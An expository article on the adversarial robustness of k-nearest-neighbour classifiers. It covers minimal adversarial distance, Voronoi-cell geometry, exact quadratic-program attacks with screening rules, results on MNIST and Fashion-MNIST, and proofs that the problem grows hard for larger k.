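# Adversarial robustness of k-nearest-neighbour classifiers and minimum-norm adversarial examples

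## Nearest-neighbour classifiers and the smallest change that flips a prediction

A k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) classifier labels a new input by finding the k stored examples closest to it and taking a majority vote among their labels. Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges devised the method in 1951, and people still use it for recommendation, anomaly detection and data mining, partly because they can see which examples decided a given case. It has essentially no training phase. The classifier consists of the stored examples (the training set), the number k and a way of measuring distance. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, for instance, becomes a list of 784 numbers, or a point in 784-dimensional space. "Closest" usually means closest in straight-line (Euclidean) distance.

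An *adversarial example* is an input altered so that its label changes, and the size of the smallest alteration that works measures how robust the classifier is at that input. In *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2025) built a classifier with k = 1 from black-and-white versions of 4s and 9s in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. It correctly labelled one test image as a 4. Changing 13 of the image's 784 pixels made the label 9, and no change to fewer pixels would have done so. For neural networks, the size of the smallest alteration is usually impractical to compute. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* that computing it is NP-hard even for networks built from the simplest common units, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. For nearest-neighbour classifiers with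 k = 1, it can be computed efficiently.

### The vote and its ties

The training set consists of points x₁, …, xₙ with labels y₁, …, yₙ, and f(z) is the label that the classifier gives to an input z. The classifier finds the k training points closest to z and returns the most common label among them. With k = 1 (1-NN), it returns the label of the closest point.

When k is even, the vote can tie. Barceló and colleagues give an extreme example with k = 2 on the number line, where odd integers are labelled positive and even integers negative. Every point on the line then has one positive and one negative neighbour, so every prediction depends on the tie-breaking rule. If ties go to the positive class, even the negative training points are classified as positive. An odd k prevents ties when there are two classes, which is why most work on the subject uses k = 1, 3, 5 and so on. With three or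 more classes, ties can still occur because three neighbours can have three different labels, and an implementation then needs a further rule.

Even when k is odd, two training points can be equally far from z and tie for the last place among its k nearest neighbours. In the rule Barceló and colleagues use, a ball around z grows until it contains (k + 1)/2 points of one class, and z receives that class's label. If both classes reach that number at the same radius, the label is positive. Ties in distance occur only on thin surfaces between regions, so they hardly affect accuracy. But the smallest label-changing perturbations end on those surfaces, so a careful definition has to account for ties.

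### The minimal adversarial distance

A perturbation δ is a list of changes, one number per coordinate, that turns z into z + δ. The *minimal adversarial distance* at z is

ε* = min ‖δ‖ such that f(z + δ) ≠ f(z),

where ‖δ‖ is the length of δ. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, use the name "robustness radius" for the same quantity, and they define it as an infimum, the greatest lower bound on the lengths that work, rather than a minimum. The difference comes from ties. Put a negative training point at 0 and a positive one at 2, with ties going to the positive class. An input at 0.4 flips on reaching 1, so ε* = 0.6. An input at 1.7 does not flip on reaching 1, but it flips at any point beyond, so ε* = 0.7 although no perturbation of exactly that length works.

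The length of a change depends on the norm used to measure it, and three norms are common. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the coordinates. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single coordinate.

Two-pixel images, with each pixel's brightness between 0 and 1, are enough to show the effect. Suppose a 1-NN classifier has two training images, a dark one at (0.1, 0.1) and a bright one at (0.7, 0.9), and the input is identical to the dark one. To flip the label, an attacker has to move the input to the line of points equally far from both images, or just past it.

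| Norm | Smallest perturbation | ε* |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 |
| ℓ1 | (0, 0.625) | 0.625 |
| ℓ∞ | (0.357, 0.357) | 0.357 |

Under ℓ2, the smallest change is perpendicular to the boundary line. Under ℓ1, it alters only the second pixel, where the two training images differ most. Under ℓ∞, it alters both pixels equally, because changing the second pixel as much as the first does not increase the norm. In every row the classifier finds neighbours by Euclidean distance, and only the norm used to measure the attacker's change differs.

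Robustness in one norm does not carry over to another. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) prove this in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* with two classes that lie on concentric spheres. The boundary that is farthest from both classes in ℓ2 is the sphere halfway between them. The best boundary for ℓ∞ comes so close to the inner sphere in places that, in d dimensions, an ℓ2 perturbation of order 1/√d is enough to cross it. They conclude that in general no single boundary is optimally robust in all norms. Most work on nearest neighbours uses ℓ2, and ε* refers to ℓ2 from here on unless another norm is named.

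### Bounds from above and from below

The length of any perturbation that flips the label is an upper bound on ε*. An *attack* is a procedure that searches for such perturbations. In the two-pixel example, replacing the input with the bright training image is a successful attack of length 1, twice the true value of ε*. A *certificate* is a proof that no perturbation shorter than some length changes the label, so that length is a lower bound on ε*. The two bounds are equal only when the attack has found the shortest perturbation that flips the label and the certificate is as strong as possible. When they differ, we can't tell from the gap alone which bound is loose.

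Wang, Liu and colleagues compared lower and upper bounds on ε* with its exact value for 1-NN on 100 correctly classified MNIST images. The exact mean was 1.491. A certificate that takes little compute gave a mean lower bound of 1.370, and an attack that pushed each image towards the average image of another class gave a mean upper bound of 4.561. The attack flipped the label every time, but a tester who relied on it alone would have overestimated the classifier's robustness by a factor of about three.

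### Mean distance and robust error

Researchers usually summarise the distances on a test set with one of two numbers. The first is the mean of ε*, normally over the inputs that the classifier labels correctly. The second is the *robust error* at a fixed radius r, which is the share of test inputs that the classifier already mislabels or can be made to mislabel by a perturbation no longer than r. At r = 0 this is the ordinary test error.

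The two can rank classifiers differently. Here are made-up distances for two classifiers on the same five inputs, all of them correctly labelled:

| Classifier | ε* on the five inputs | Mean ε* | Robust error, r = 1 | Robust error, r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 3.0, 3.6 | 1.5 | 60% | 60% |
| B | 1.1, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 1.3 | 1.2 | 0% | 100% |

Classifier A has the better mean because two inputs lie far from any boundary. It does much worse than the other classifier against an attacker limited to r = 1, but better at r = 2. If every input is correctly labelled, the mean of ε* equals the integral over all r ≥ 0 of one minus the robust error at r, so the mean reflects robust error at every radius rather than at just one. If an application sets a definite limit on what an attacker can change, robust error at that limit is the more useful figure. Without such a limit, the choice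 of r is somewhat arbitrary and can decide which classifier ranks higher.

Both figures need to be read alongside accuracy, since a classifier that gives every input the same label has an infinite ε* everywhere but is useless. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri therefore work with *astuteness*, the share of inputs that are correctly labelled and have ε* of at least r. Except for inputs whose ε* is exactly r, astuteness is one minus the robust error. They add that measuring it directly requires certified lower bounds. An attack may miss an adversarial example within r, so attacks tend to understate robust error, while certificates tend to overstate it.

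The gap between the lower and upper bounds on robust error can be wide, as Wang, Liu and colleagues' results on MNIST at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 show. For a small convolutional neural network, an attack showed that the robust error was at least 81.68%, but the certification methods of the time certified no inputs, so the upper bound was 100%. For 1-NN, the lower and upper bounds were both 27.06%. The network had a lower ordinary test error (1.07% against 3.41%), and the researchers expected 1-NN to be too inaccurate on harder image datasets for the comparison to be very informative there.

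### Cells, facets and bisectors

Exact answers exist for 1-NN for a geometric reason, which is easiest to see in the plane. The *bisector* of two training points is the straight line of points equally far from both. It crosses the segment between them at its midpoint, at right angles, and separates the inputs closer to the first point from those closer to the second. With many training points, the region where x₁ is the nearest is called the *Voronoi cell* of x₁. This region is the overlap of half-planes, one for each other training point. It is therefore a convex polygon, possibly unbounded, and its edges lie on bisectors.

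In higher dimensions, the bisector of two points is a hyperplane, the cells are polyhedra, and the flat pieces of their boundaries are called *facets*. The boundaries are flat under Euclidean distance but can bend under other distances.

For larger k, the useful regions are those whose inputs share the same set of k nearest training points. These are the *order-k Voronoi cells*, and the ordinary cells are the case k = 1. Suppose three training points lie on a line at positions 0, 2 and 5. Their bisectors cross the line at 1, 2.5 and 3.5. With k = 1, the cells meet at 1 and 3.5. The bisector at 2.5 is not a boundary, because the middle point is closer there than either outer point. With k = 2, the only boundary is at 2.5. The nearest pair is {0, 2} to the left of it and {2, 5} to the right, so the pair {0, 5} has no cell.

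In *Adversarial Examples for k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers Based on Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams*, Sitawarin, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2020) call a bisector active if it contains a facet and inactive otherwise. An order-k cell has at most k(n − k) facets, since each facet separates one of the k neighbours from one of the n − k points outside the set. Crossing a facet replaces that neighbour with that outside point.

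A swap does not always change the prediction. If all three neighbours of an input have the same label, at least two still have it after one swap, so the prediction can change only after a second. Many facets therefore separate cells with the same label and are not part of the decision boundary. So ε* is the distance from z to the nearest cell in which a different label wins the vote. Sitawarin, Kornaropoulos and colleagues call these *adversarial cells*, though they compare each cell's label with the input's true label instead of its predicted one. The two are the same when the input is correctly classified.

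### Why ordinary gradient attacks fail, and what the attacker knows

All points inside a cell have the same set of neighbours, so the vote gives them the same prediction, which can change only at a facet. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, observe the same piecewise constant behaviour in decision trees and random forests, which also divide the input space into convex polyhedra.

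Most attacks on neural networks use the gradient of a loss, a number that grows as the network's output gets worse. The gradient measures how much the loss would change for a small change in each pixel, and the attack repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the loss. For k-NN this gradient is zero inside every cell and undefined on the facets where the label jumps, which take up no volume. Replacing the winning label with the share of votes does not help, because the share is also constant on each cell. In the two-pixel example, the gradient is zero at the dark image, half a unit from the boundary, and would still be zero a thousandth of a unit away, so an attacker cannot use it to find how far away the boundary is or in which direction. Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, give this as the reason most existing attacks cannot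 be applied to k-NN. It follows that a failed gradient attack is not evidence that a k-NN classifier is robust.

The distances from an input to the training points do vary smoothly, and an attacker who has those points can use these distances. The attacker can find the nearest point of a cell by solving a quadratic program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, or can replace the vote with a smooth approximation and follow its gradient.

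Both options fit the *white-box* setting, the usual assumption about what the attacker knows. Sitawarin and Wagner describe an attacker who has the training set, the value of k, the distance metric and, if the vote uses features from a neural network, all the network's weights. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri add that the attacker cannot alter the training process. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues contrast this with the *black-box* setting, in which the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the output.

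The white-box assumption is sensible for measuring robustness, even though a real attacker may have less information (the owner of a medical database, for example, may never release its records). The value of ε* depends on the classifier and the input, not on what an attacker knows, and an attacker with less information can only do as well or worse. Testing with a weak attacker can therefore overestimate robustness, and this is a particular danger for nearest-neighbour classifiers. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri found that adversarial examples crafted against other types of classifier did not succeed against nearest neighbours, but this does not guarantee robustness against an attacker who has the training set.

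## Computing the exact answer for a single nearest neighbour

With k = 1, an attacker who has the training set needs to bring the input closer to some training point of another class than to every point of the class the classifier currently gives it. The obvious method is to move the input straight towards a training point of another class and stop as soon as the label changes. The attacker repeats this for every such point and keeps the shortest perturbation. Wang, Liu and colleagues showed that the length of this perturbation can exceed the minimum by any factor. This contradicts Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), who stated in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* that the procedure finds the optimal adversarial example when k = 1.

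### Why the obvious methods fail

Suppose the input is at (0, 0), with one training point of its own class at (10, 1) and one of another class at (10, −2). The bisector of the two training points is the horizontal line at height −0.5, so the shortest perturbation moves the input straight down by 0.5. Moving towards (10, −2) instead reaches the bisector at (2.5, −0.5), after a distance of 2.55. If both training points move out to a horizontal position of 100, the shortest perturbation is still 0.5, but the route towards the point of the other class is now 25 long. In general, this route is longer than the perpendicular one by a factor of 1/cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. This factor grows without limit as θ approaches 90 degrees. Trying every point of another class would not help in this example, because there is only one.

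When each class has a single training point, the smallest adversarial change moves the input perpendicularly to the bisector between the two points. If the input's own class has several points, this move can end where another of them is the nearest neighbour, so the predicted class stays the same. *Counterfactuals for Feature-Weighted Clustering* (2026) has a parallel result for the smallest change that moves a data point into a different cluster. With two clusters, equal feature weights and no limits on the features, projecting the point onto one bisector is enough. With more clusters, the method has to use the whole target region.

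An example with three training points shows both failures. The input is at (0, 0), its own class has points at (0, 1) and (0, −2), and the other class has one point at (4, 0).

Along the straight route, the perturbed input is (t, 0). It is as close to (4, 0) as to (0, 1) when (4 − t)² = t² + 1, which gives t = 15/8 = 1.875. It crosses the bisector between (4, 0) and (0, −2) earlier, at t = 1.5, so the straight route requires a perturbation of length 1.875.

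The perpendicular route to the bisector of (0, 1) and (4, 0) has length 15/√68, or about 1.819, and ends at (1.765, −0.441). The squared distance from there is 5.19 to both (0, 1) and (4, 0) and 5.54 to (0, −2), so the other own-class point is farther away than (4, 0). No shorter perturbation can make (4, 0) the nearest neighbour, because the input must first reach this bisector. So ε* = 1.819, and the straight route is about 3% too long.

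If (0, −2) moves up to (0, −1), the perpendicular route still ends at (1.765, −0.441), but the squared distance from that endpoint to (0, −1) is only 3.43, so the input keeps its label. To change its label, the input now has to cross two bisectors, which are mirror images of each other. They meet at (1.875, 0), which is the nearest point at which the label can change.

| Own-class points | Straight route | Perpendicular to the bisector with (0, 1) | ε* |
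|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) and (0, −2) | 1.875 | 1.819 | 1.819 |
| (0, 1) and (0, −1) | 1.875 | 1.819, label unchanged | 1.875 |

So a correct method has to consider corners as well as flat facets. In the plane we could list every corner and facet, but in high dimensions the nearest point may lie where dozens of bisectors meet, and the number of combinations of bisectors grows exponentially. Computing the full Voronoi diagram of n points in d dimensions takes time of order n log n + n^⌈d/2⌉, as Wang, Liu and colleagues note, and the exponent ⌈d/2⌉ is 392 for images of 784 pixels.

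### The quadratic program

Wang, Liu and colleagues avoid building the diagram. They fix one training point xⱼ of another class and look for the shortest δ that brings z + δ at least as close to xⱼ as to every own-class point xᵢ:

minimise ½‖δ‖² such that ‖z + δ − xⱼ‖² ≤ ‖z + δ − xᵢ‖² for every own-class xᵢ.

The factor ½ only makes later formulas tidier. Each constraint looks quadratic, but expanding both sides gives

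‖z − xⱼ‖² + 2δ · (z − xⱼ) + ‖δ‖² ≤ ‖z − xᵢ‖² + 2δ · (z − xᵢ) + ‖δ‖².

The term ‖δ‖² appears on both sides and cancels. After collecting the rest and dividing by two, we have

aᵢ · δ + bᵢ ≥ 0, where aᵢ = xⱼ − xᵢ and bᵢ = (‖z − xᵢ‖² − ‖z − xⱼ‖²)/2.

This constraint is linear in δ and restricts z + δ to one side of the bisector of xᵢ and xⱼ. Minimising a squared length under linear inequalities is a convex quadratic program (QP). If εⱼ is the length of the solution for xⱼ, then ε* is the smallest εⱼ over all training points of other classes.

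Taking the minimum over j gives exactly ε* even though the constraints ignore the other points outside the input's own class. If one of those points is closer to z + δ than xⱼ is, the nearest neighbour still has a different label from z, so the perturbation succeeds. Conversely, any perturbation that changes the label makes some xⱼ the nearest neighbour, so it satisfies all the constraints for that xⱼ. If a tie on a bisector goes to the original class, the QP gives the infimum.

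In the three-point example, the constraint from (0, 1) is 4δ₁ − δ₂ ≥ 7.5 and the constraint from (0, −2) is 4δ₁ + 2δ₂ ≥ 6. The solution (1.765, −0.441) satisfies the first with equality and the second with 4δ₁ + 2δ₂ = 6.18. Moving (0, −2) to (0, −1) changes its constraint to 4δ₁ + δ₂ ≥ 7.5. Adding this to the constraint from (0, 1) gives 8δ₁ ≥ 15, so δ₁ ≥ 1.875 and no solution can be shorter than 1.875.

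Polynomial-time algorithms for convex QPs have existed since 1980, and there is one QP for each point of another class, so the whole computation takes polynomial time. Barceló and colleagues also obtain a polynomial-time algorithm by minimising the distance over polyhedra. The region around xⱼ may have a huge number of corners, but a QP solver doesn't have to enumerate them because it works from the list of at most n − 1 inequalities.

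### The dual problem

A polynomial-time algorithm can still be slow. A training set of n points leads to roughly n QPs with roughly n constraints each, and Wang, Liu and colleagues say that solving them naively takes more than order n³ time. A commercial solver took 20 seconds to solve one QP with n = 6,000. An MNIST image requires about 54,000 QPs, one for each training image of another digit, which would take twelve and a half days at 20 seconds each.

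Their faster solver works on the *dual* of each QP, an equivalent problem with one unknown for each own-class point. To derive it, give every constraint a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0 and form the Lagrangian

L(δ, λ) = ½‖δ‖² − Σ λᵢ(aᵢ · δ + bᵢ).

If δ satisfies the constraints, every bracket is at least zero, so L is at most ½‖δ‖². The smallest value of L over all δ therefore cannot exceed the optimum of the QP. Setting the derivative with respect to δ to zero shows where L is smallest:

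δ = Σ λᵢaᵢ = Σ λᵢ(xⱼ − xᵢ).

Substituting this back into L leaves a function of the multipliers alone:

D(λ) = −½‖Σ λᵢaᵢ‖² − Σ λᵢbᵢ.

The dual problem is to maximise D over nonnegative multipliers. Any such multipliers give a lower bound on ½εⱼ², so the dual is also useful for certificates. The maximum equals ½εⱼ² if no own-class point coincides with xⱼ. This follows from Slater's condition, which requires some δ that satisfies every constraint strictly. The δ that moves the input to xⱼ does so.

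A multiplier can be positive at the optimum only if the perturbed input lies on the corresponding bisector. The smallest perturbation δ is therefore a weighted sum of the vectors from a few own-class points to xⱼ. With own-class points at (0, 1) and (0, −2), only (0, 1) has a positive multiplier, 7.5/17 = 0.441, and δ is 0.441 × (4, −1). If the second point is at (0, −1) instead, both multipliers equal 0.234. The vertical parts of (4, −1) and (4, 1) cancel, so δ is (1.875, 0).

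### Greedy coordinate ascent

Each multiplier only has to be non-negative, so a solver can change one at a time without violating the constraints on the others. Wang, Liu and colleagues start with all multipliers at zero, which corresponds to the unperturbed input. The derivative of D with respect to λᵢ is −(aᵢ · δ + bᵢ), the amount by which the current δ violates constraint i. At each step, their algorithm picks the multiplier with the largest derivative in absolute value, after discounting any change that would take a multiplier below zero. It then adds the derivative divided by ‖aᵢ‖² to that multiplier, or sets the multiplier to zero if the sum would be negative.

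A full step moves the perturbed input perpendicularly onto one bisector, usually the one whose constraint is most violated. If an earlier step overshot, a later one reduces the multiplier. The algorithm resembles sequential minimal optimisation, which trains support vector machines, but that method has to adjust two variables together because its problem includes an equality constraint.

In the first version of the example, the initial violations are 7.5 for (0, 1) and 6 for (0, −2). The algorithm picks (0, 1), sets its multiplier to 7.5/17 and arrives at (1.765, −0.441). Both constraints now hold, so it stops after one step.

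The second version takes longer. The first step ends at the same place, where the constraint from (0, −1) is still violated by 0.88. Correcting that disturbs the constraint from (0, 1), so the algorithm alternates between the two. Each step reduces the remaining error in the multipliers to 15/17 of its previous value, so bringing both within 1% of their final values takes about forty steps. A solver that stops too soon may return a perturbation that doesn't quite change the label.

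The method is fast in practice because few multipliers are ever positive. On 100 of the MNIST QPs, the solutions had an average of about 50 positive multipliers out of several thousand. With a tenth of the MNIST training images, greedy coordinate ascent was more than 60 times faster than three standard solvers (SCS, CVXOPT and ECOS).

### Screening out constraints and whole problems

Wang, Liu and colleagues save more time with two screening rules. One removes own-class points from a QP before the solver starts. If bᵢ is positive, the input is already closer to xⱼ than to xᵢ, and its distance from the bisector between those two points is bᵢ/‖aᵢ‖. If that distance exceeds the length of the optimal perturbation δ*, the perturbation can't reach the bisector, so the constraint for xᵢ has no effect and λᵢ = 0.

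The proof uses the dual. At the optimum, the derivative of D with respect to λᵢ is −(aᵢ · δ* + bᵢ), which is at most ‖aᵢ‖‖δ*‖ − bᵢ. If this bound is negative, decreasing λᵢ would increase D, so λᵢ must be zero.

The length of δ* is unknown at this stage, but the solver can apply the rule using the upper bound ‖xⱼ − z‖, which holds because moving the input onto xⱼ always satisfies the constraints. Suppose the example had another own-class point at (−20, 0). Its bisector with (4, 0) is 8 units from the input, on the opposite side from (4, 0), and δ* is at most 4 units long, so the solver can ignore this point. In general, the rule removes every own-class point more than three times as far from the input as xⱼ.

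The other rule removes whole QPs. Suppose the algorithm has already found a successful perturbation of length ε̄. For an untried xⱼ, choose an own-class point xᵢ that is closer to the input than xⱼ is. To reach the region around xⱼ, the input has to cross the bisector of xᵢ and xⱼ, which lies at distance −bᵢ/‖aᵢ‖. If that distance is more than ε̄, xⱼ can't improve on the current answer. If the example had another point of the other class at (0, 6), its bisector with (0, 1) would be 3.5 units from the input. Once the algorithm has found the perturbation of length 1.819 towards (4, 0), it can skip the QP for (0, 6).

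This works best when a short perturbation is found early, so the full algorithm first sorts the points of other classes by their distance from the input. It then applies the rule to each point in that order and solves a QP only if the rule fails to exclude the point. For each xⱼ, the researchers tried only eight own-class points, because trying more removes more QPs but also takes more time.

On MNIST, sorting and screening left an average of 2.53 out of about 54,000 QPs to solve per image. The answer is still exact, because every skipped QP provably has a solution longer than one already found. Without sorting, the average rose to 25.49 QPs, and the time per image rose from 8.3 to 36.7 seconds. If each QP takes about as long in both cases, other work must take around 5 of the 8.3 seconds.

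### Other norms and limits on pixel values

The same constraints work when the attacker's change is measured in another norm, provided that the classifier still uses Euclidean distance to find neighbours. The bisectors stay flat and only the objective changes. For ℓ∞, the problem is to minimise a single number v subject to

aᵢ · δ + bᵢ ≥ 0 for every own-class xᵢ, and −v ≤ δₜ ≤ v for every coordinate t.

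For ℓ1, each coordinate has its own limit uₜ, with −uₜ ≤ δₜ ≤ uₜ, and the objective is the sum of the limits. The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ problems are both linear programs, which minimise a linear function under linear inequalities, and standard solvers handle them efficiently. The only change to the screening rules is that the distance to a bisector must be measured in the attacker's norm. This distance is |bᵢ| divided by the sum of the absolute entries of aᵢ for ℓ∞, and |bᵢ| divided by the largest absolute entry of aᵢ for ℓ1.

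The smallest perturbation can end on different bisectors in different norms. With own-class points again at (0, 1) and (0, −2), the ℓ1 optimum is (1.875, 0), with length 1.875. Like the ℓ2 optimum, it lies only on the bisector with (0, 1). The ℓ∞ optimum is (1.75, −0.5), with length 1.75, where the two bisectors meet.

None of these programs requires the perturbed input to be a valid image, so if brightness runs from 0 to 1, the solution may include pixels below 0 or above 1. This is likely on MNIST, where most of the background is completely black. Since δ is a weighted sum of the differences xⱼ − xᵢ, a pixel that is black in both z and xⱼ but lighter in an own-class image xᵢ with a positive multiplier will be below 0.

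Adding the constraints 0 ≤ zₜ + δₜ ≤ 1 for every pixel keeps the adversarial example a valid image. The constraints are linear, so the problem remains a QP (or a linear program), with 1,568 more inequalities for an MNIST image. It always has a solution because xⱼ is a valid image. The minimal adversarial distance either stays the same or increases, so the distance computed without the constraints is still a lower bound.

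Clipping the unrestricted solution to the permitted range does not always give the optimum within that range. Suppose the three-point example omits (0, −2), which had no effect on the ℓ2 answer, and both coordinates must be between 0 and 4. Clipping (1.765, −0.441) gives (1.765, 0), which is still closer to (0, 1) than to (4, 0). The optimum within the limits is (1.875, 0).

### Results on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST

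Wang, Liu and colleagues also tried other attacks on the 100 MNIST images behind the earlier figures, and repeated the comparison on 100 images from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing. QP-1 and QP-10 use the same solver but consider only the nearest one or ten training images of other classes. Naive-1 moves straight towards a nearby image of another class, and Naive-10 tries ten such images and keeps the best result. The mean attack moves towards the average image of another class, and the substitute attack targets a smoothed version of the classifier. The table also includes a certificate that doesn't require solving any QP.

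| Method | Gives | MNIST, mean ℓ2 length | MNIST, total seconds | Fashion-MNIST, mean ℓ2 length | Fashion-MNIST, total seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | ε* | 1.491 | 177.5 | 1.128 | 130.8 |
| Certificate | lower bound | 1.370 | 101.9 | 1.073 | 100.7 |
| QP-1 | upper bound | 1.530 | 43.7 | 1.142 | 38.3 |
| QP-10 | upper bound | 1.491 | 108.4 | 1.128 | 65.9 |
| Substitute | upper bound | 1.616 | 164.2 | 1.264 | 145.8 |
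| Naive-10 | upper bound | 1.755 | 512.2 | 1.413 | 504.3 |
| Naive-1 | upper bound | 1.851 | 145.3 | 1.446 | 115.8 |
| Mean | upper bound | 4.561 | 41.0 | 4.179 | 39.4 |

The times are totals for all 100 images, averaged over five runs. That is less than two seconds per image for the exact method, compared with 8.3 seconds when the researchers processed images one at a time, so they presumably processed several in parallel for the table.

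Moving straight towards a nearby image overestimated the mean distance by 24% on MNIST and 28% on Fashion-MNIST. Trying ten images reduced the excess only to 18% and 25%, and took about three to four times as long as computing the exact answer. Choosing the direction correctly helped far more than trying additional targets. Solving the QP for a single image (QP-1) gave a mean within 3% of the exact value on both datasets. QP-10 matched the exact mean to three decimal places, although it doesn't guarantee that its answers are optimal.

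The comparison probably overstates the advantage of the QP methods somewhat. Every point on a straight line between two valid images is a valid image, so the naive and mean attacks always stay within the pixel limits. The QP has no such limits, so part of its advantage may come from pixel values that no real image could have. The size of this effect is unclear without exact figures computed with the limits.

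### The region-based method

In parallel, Yang and colleagues developed an exact method for k = 1. Their *region-based attack* finds the closest point to the input in each Voronoi cell with a different label, then keeps the closest of these points. Each cell has up to n − 1 constraints, because the method compares the cell's training point xⱼ with every other training point. The QPs of Wang, Liu and colleagues compare xⱼ only with points in the input's own class, which gives the same final minimum with about a tenth of the constraints when there are ten equally common classes. Sitawarin, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, who use the same fast dual solver in their own algorithm, confirm that both methods are exact for k = 1.

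The region-based attack covers more kinds of classifier. Yang and colleagues prove that it finds an optimal adversarial example in the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms for any classifier built from convex polyhedra with one label each. The running time is the number of polyhedra multiplied by a polynomial in the number of constraints and dimensions. A 1-NN classifier has n polyhedra and a decision tree has one for each leaf, so the exact search is manageable for both. A forest of T trees with L leaves each can have as many as Lᵀ polyhedra, which makes the exact search impractical.

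They also credit Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019) with introducing the optimal 1-NN attack at about the same time. *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* is mainly about training neural networks on perturbed images that stay within the Voronoi cell of the original. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell point out that projecting a point onto a Euclidean cell is a quadratic program, and that in practice very few training points shape any one cell. Their experiments used only the ten nearest images from each of the other classes as constraints.

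Yang and colleagues tested their attack on nine two-class datasets, with 100 correctly classified inputs from each, and measured perturbations in ℓ∞. They first reduced the image datasets to 25 dimensions. Moving straight towards the nearest point of the other class gave mean distances between 1.2 and 2.9 times the exact value. The ratio was largest on the Australian dataset, where the mean was 0.442 for the straight-line method and 0.151 for the exact one. An approximate version that searched only the cells of nearby points matched the exact mean to three decimal places on five datasets and exceeded it by at most 0.003 on the other four.

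## How hard the problem becomes with more neighbours or another metric

With k = 1, the exact method needs at most one quadratic program for each training point of another class. With a larger k, the input has to enter the region of a whole set of k training points, and there are far more sets than points. Yang and colleagues put the number of order-k cells at up to "n choose k", the number of ways to pick k points out of n. Each cell has up to k(n − k) constraints, one for each possible facet. For a training set the size of MNIST (n = 60,000), this gives:

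| k | Candidate sets | Constraints per cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60,000 | 59,999 |
| 3 | 3.6 × 10¹³ | 179,991 |
| 5 | 6.5 × 10²¹ | 299,975 |

A computer that processed a billion sets per second would need about 200,000 years for k = 5. The problem becomes this hard because the number of quadratic programs grows very rapidly with k, although the number of constraints grows only in proportion to k.

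Many candidate sets have no cell, so these counts are upper limits. If all the training points lie on a line, the k nearest to any input are consecutive, which leaves 59,996 cells for k = 5. At the other extreme, if each training point has a 1 in a different coordinate and zeros elsewhere, the centre of any k points is closer to them than to the rest, so every candidate set has a cell.

### Counterfactual explanations

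The most precise results on how hard the problem is come from research on explaining predictions. A *counterfactual explanation* is an input near the original input z that the classifier labels differently, which shows a user what would have had to be different for another outcome. The closest counterfactual is the minimum-norm adversarial example. Barceló and colleagues study the yes-or-no question of whether any input within a given distance ℓ of z is labelled differently.

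They assume two classes and an odd k. Excluding some (k − 1)/2 negative training points, a perturbed input is classified as positive if (k + 1)/2 positive training points are at least as close to it as every remaining negative point. For k = 3, this means two positive points are at least as close as all but one of the negative points. Under Euclidean distance, each comparison is a linear inequality, so each choice of positive points and excluded negative points defines a polyhedron, and the positive region is the union of these polyhedra. The closest positive input can therefore be found by solving one quadratic program per polyhedron and taking the best solution. Wang, Liu and colleagues had already written down the same programs for k = 3, but did not analyse how the running time depends on k.

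For fixed k, the number of polyhedra is polynomial in n, so the total running time is n^O(k), meaning n to a power at most proportional to k. That is polynomial, but it's of little practical use. With k = 5 and 30,000 training points in each class, there are about 2.0 × 10²¹ polyhedra, each with 89,994 constraints.

Barceló and colleagues award ties to the positive class, so when the target class is negative, the inequalities are strict and the target region excludes its boundary. Their algorithm solves the program with the boundary included and answers yes only if the optimum is strictly below ℓ. It first checks that the region is non-empty even when its boundary is excluded. Without this check, a positive and a negative training point at the same position would cause an error, since no input is strictly closer to one than to the other.

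Barceló and colleagues leave open whether polynomial time is possible for k ≥ 3 with an unlimited number of labels. With k = 1, all labels other than the input's own can be merged into one, but with k = 5 this fails because a label can win with two votes if the other three neighbours all have different labels. Their method extends to more labels, but takes time exponential in the number of labels. For fixed k, however, the cell count of Yang and colleagues seems to imply that polynomial time is possible, at least if we ignore ties on the boundaries. The k points that define a cell determine the winning label however many labels exist, and there are at most "n choose k" cells, which is polynomial in n.

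### Why k stays in the exponent

An algorithm's running time could depend on k much less severely than n^O(k). A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* if some algorithm solves it in time f(k) · nᶜ, where f can grow arbitrarily fast but the exponent c doesn't depend on k. For example, with n = 60,000 and k = 5, n⁵ is about 7.8 × 10²³, whereas 2⁵ · n² is about 1.2 × 10¹¹.

Barceló and colleagues prove that the Euclidean problem is *W[1]-hard* with k as the parameter. W[1] is the counterpart of NP in parameterized complexity. A fixed-parameter algorithm for any W[1]-hard problem would give one for every problem in W[1], which most complexity theorists believe is impossible. They also prove that the problem is *NP-complete* if k is part of the input instead of a fixed number. NP contains the yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. The NP-complete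 problems are the hardest in NP, so a polynomial-time algorithm for one would give one for every problem in NP.

Both proofs start from the problem of finding a clique, a group of nodes in a graph that all have edges to each other. Deciding whether a graph has a clique of q nodes is hard even if the graph is regular, meaning every node has the same number of edges. Barceló and colleagues convert a regular graph into a training set for a classifier with k = 2q − 1. The graph has a clique of q nodes exactly when ε* for one particular input is no larger than a known length, so a fast way to check this bound would also be a fast way to decide whether the clique exists.

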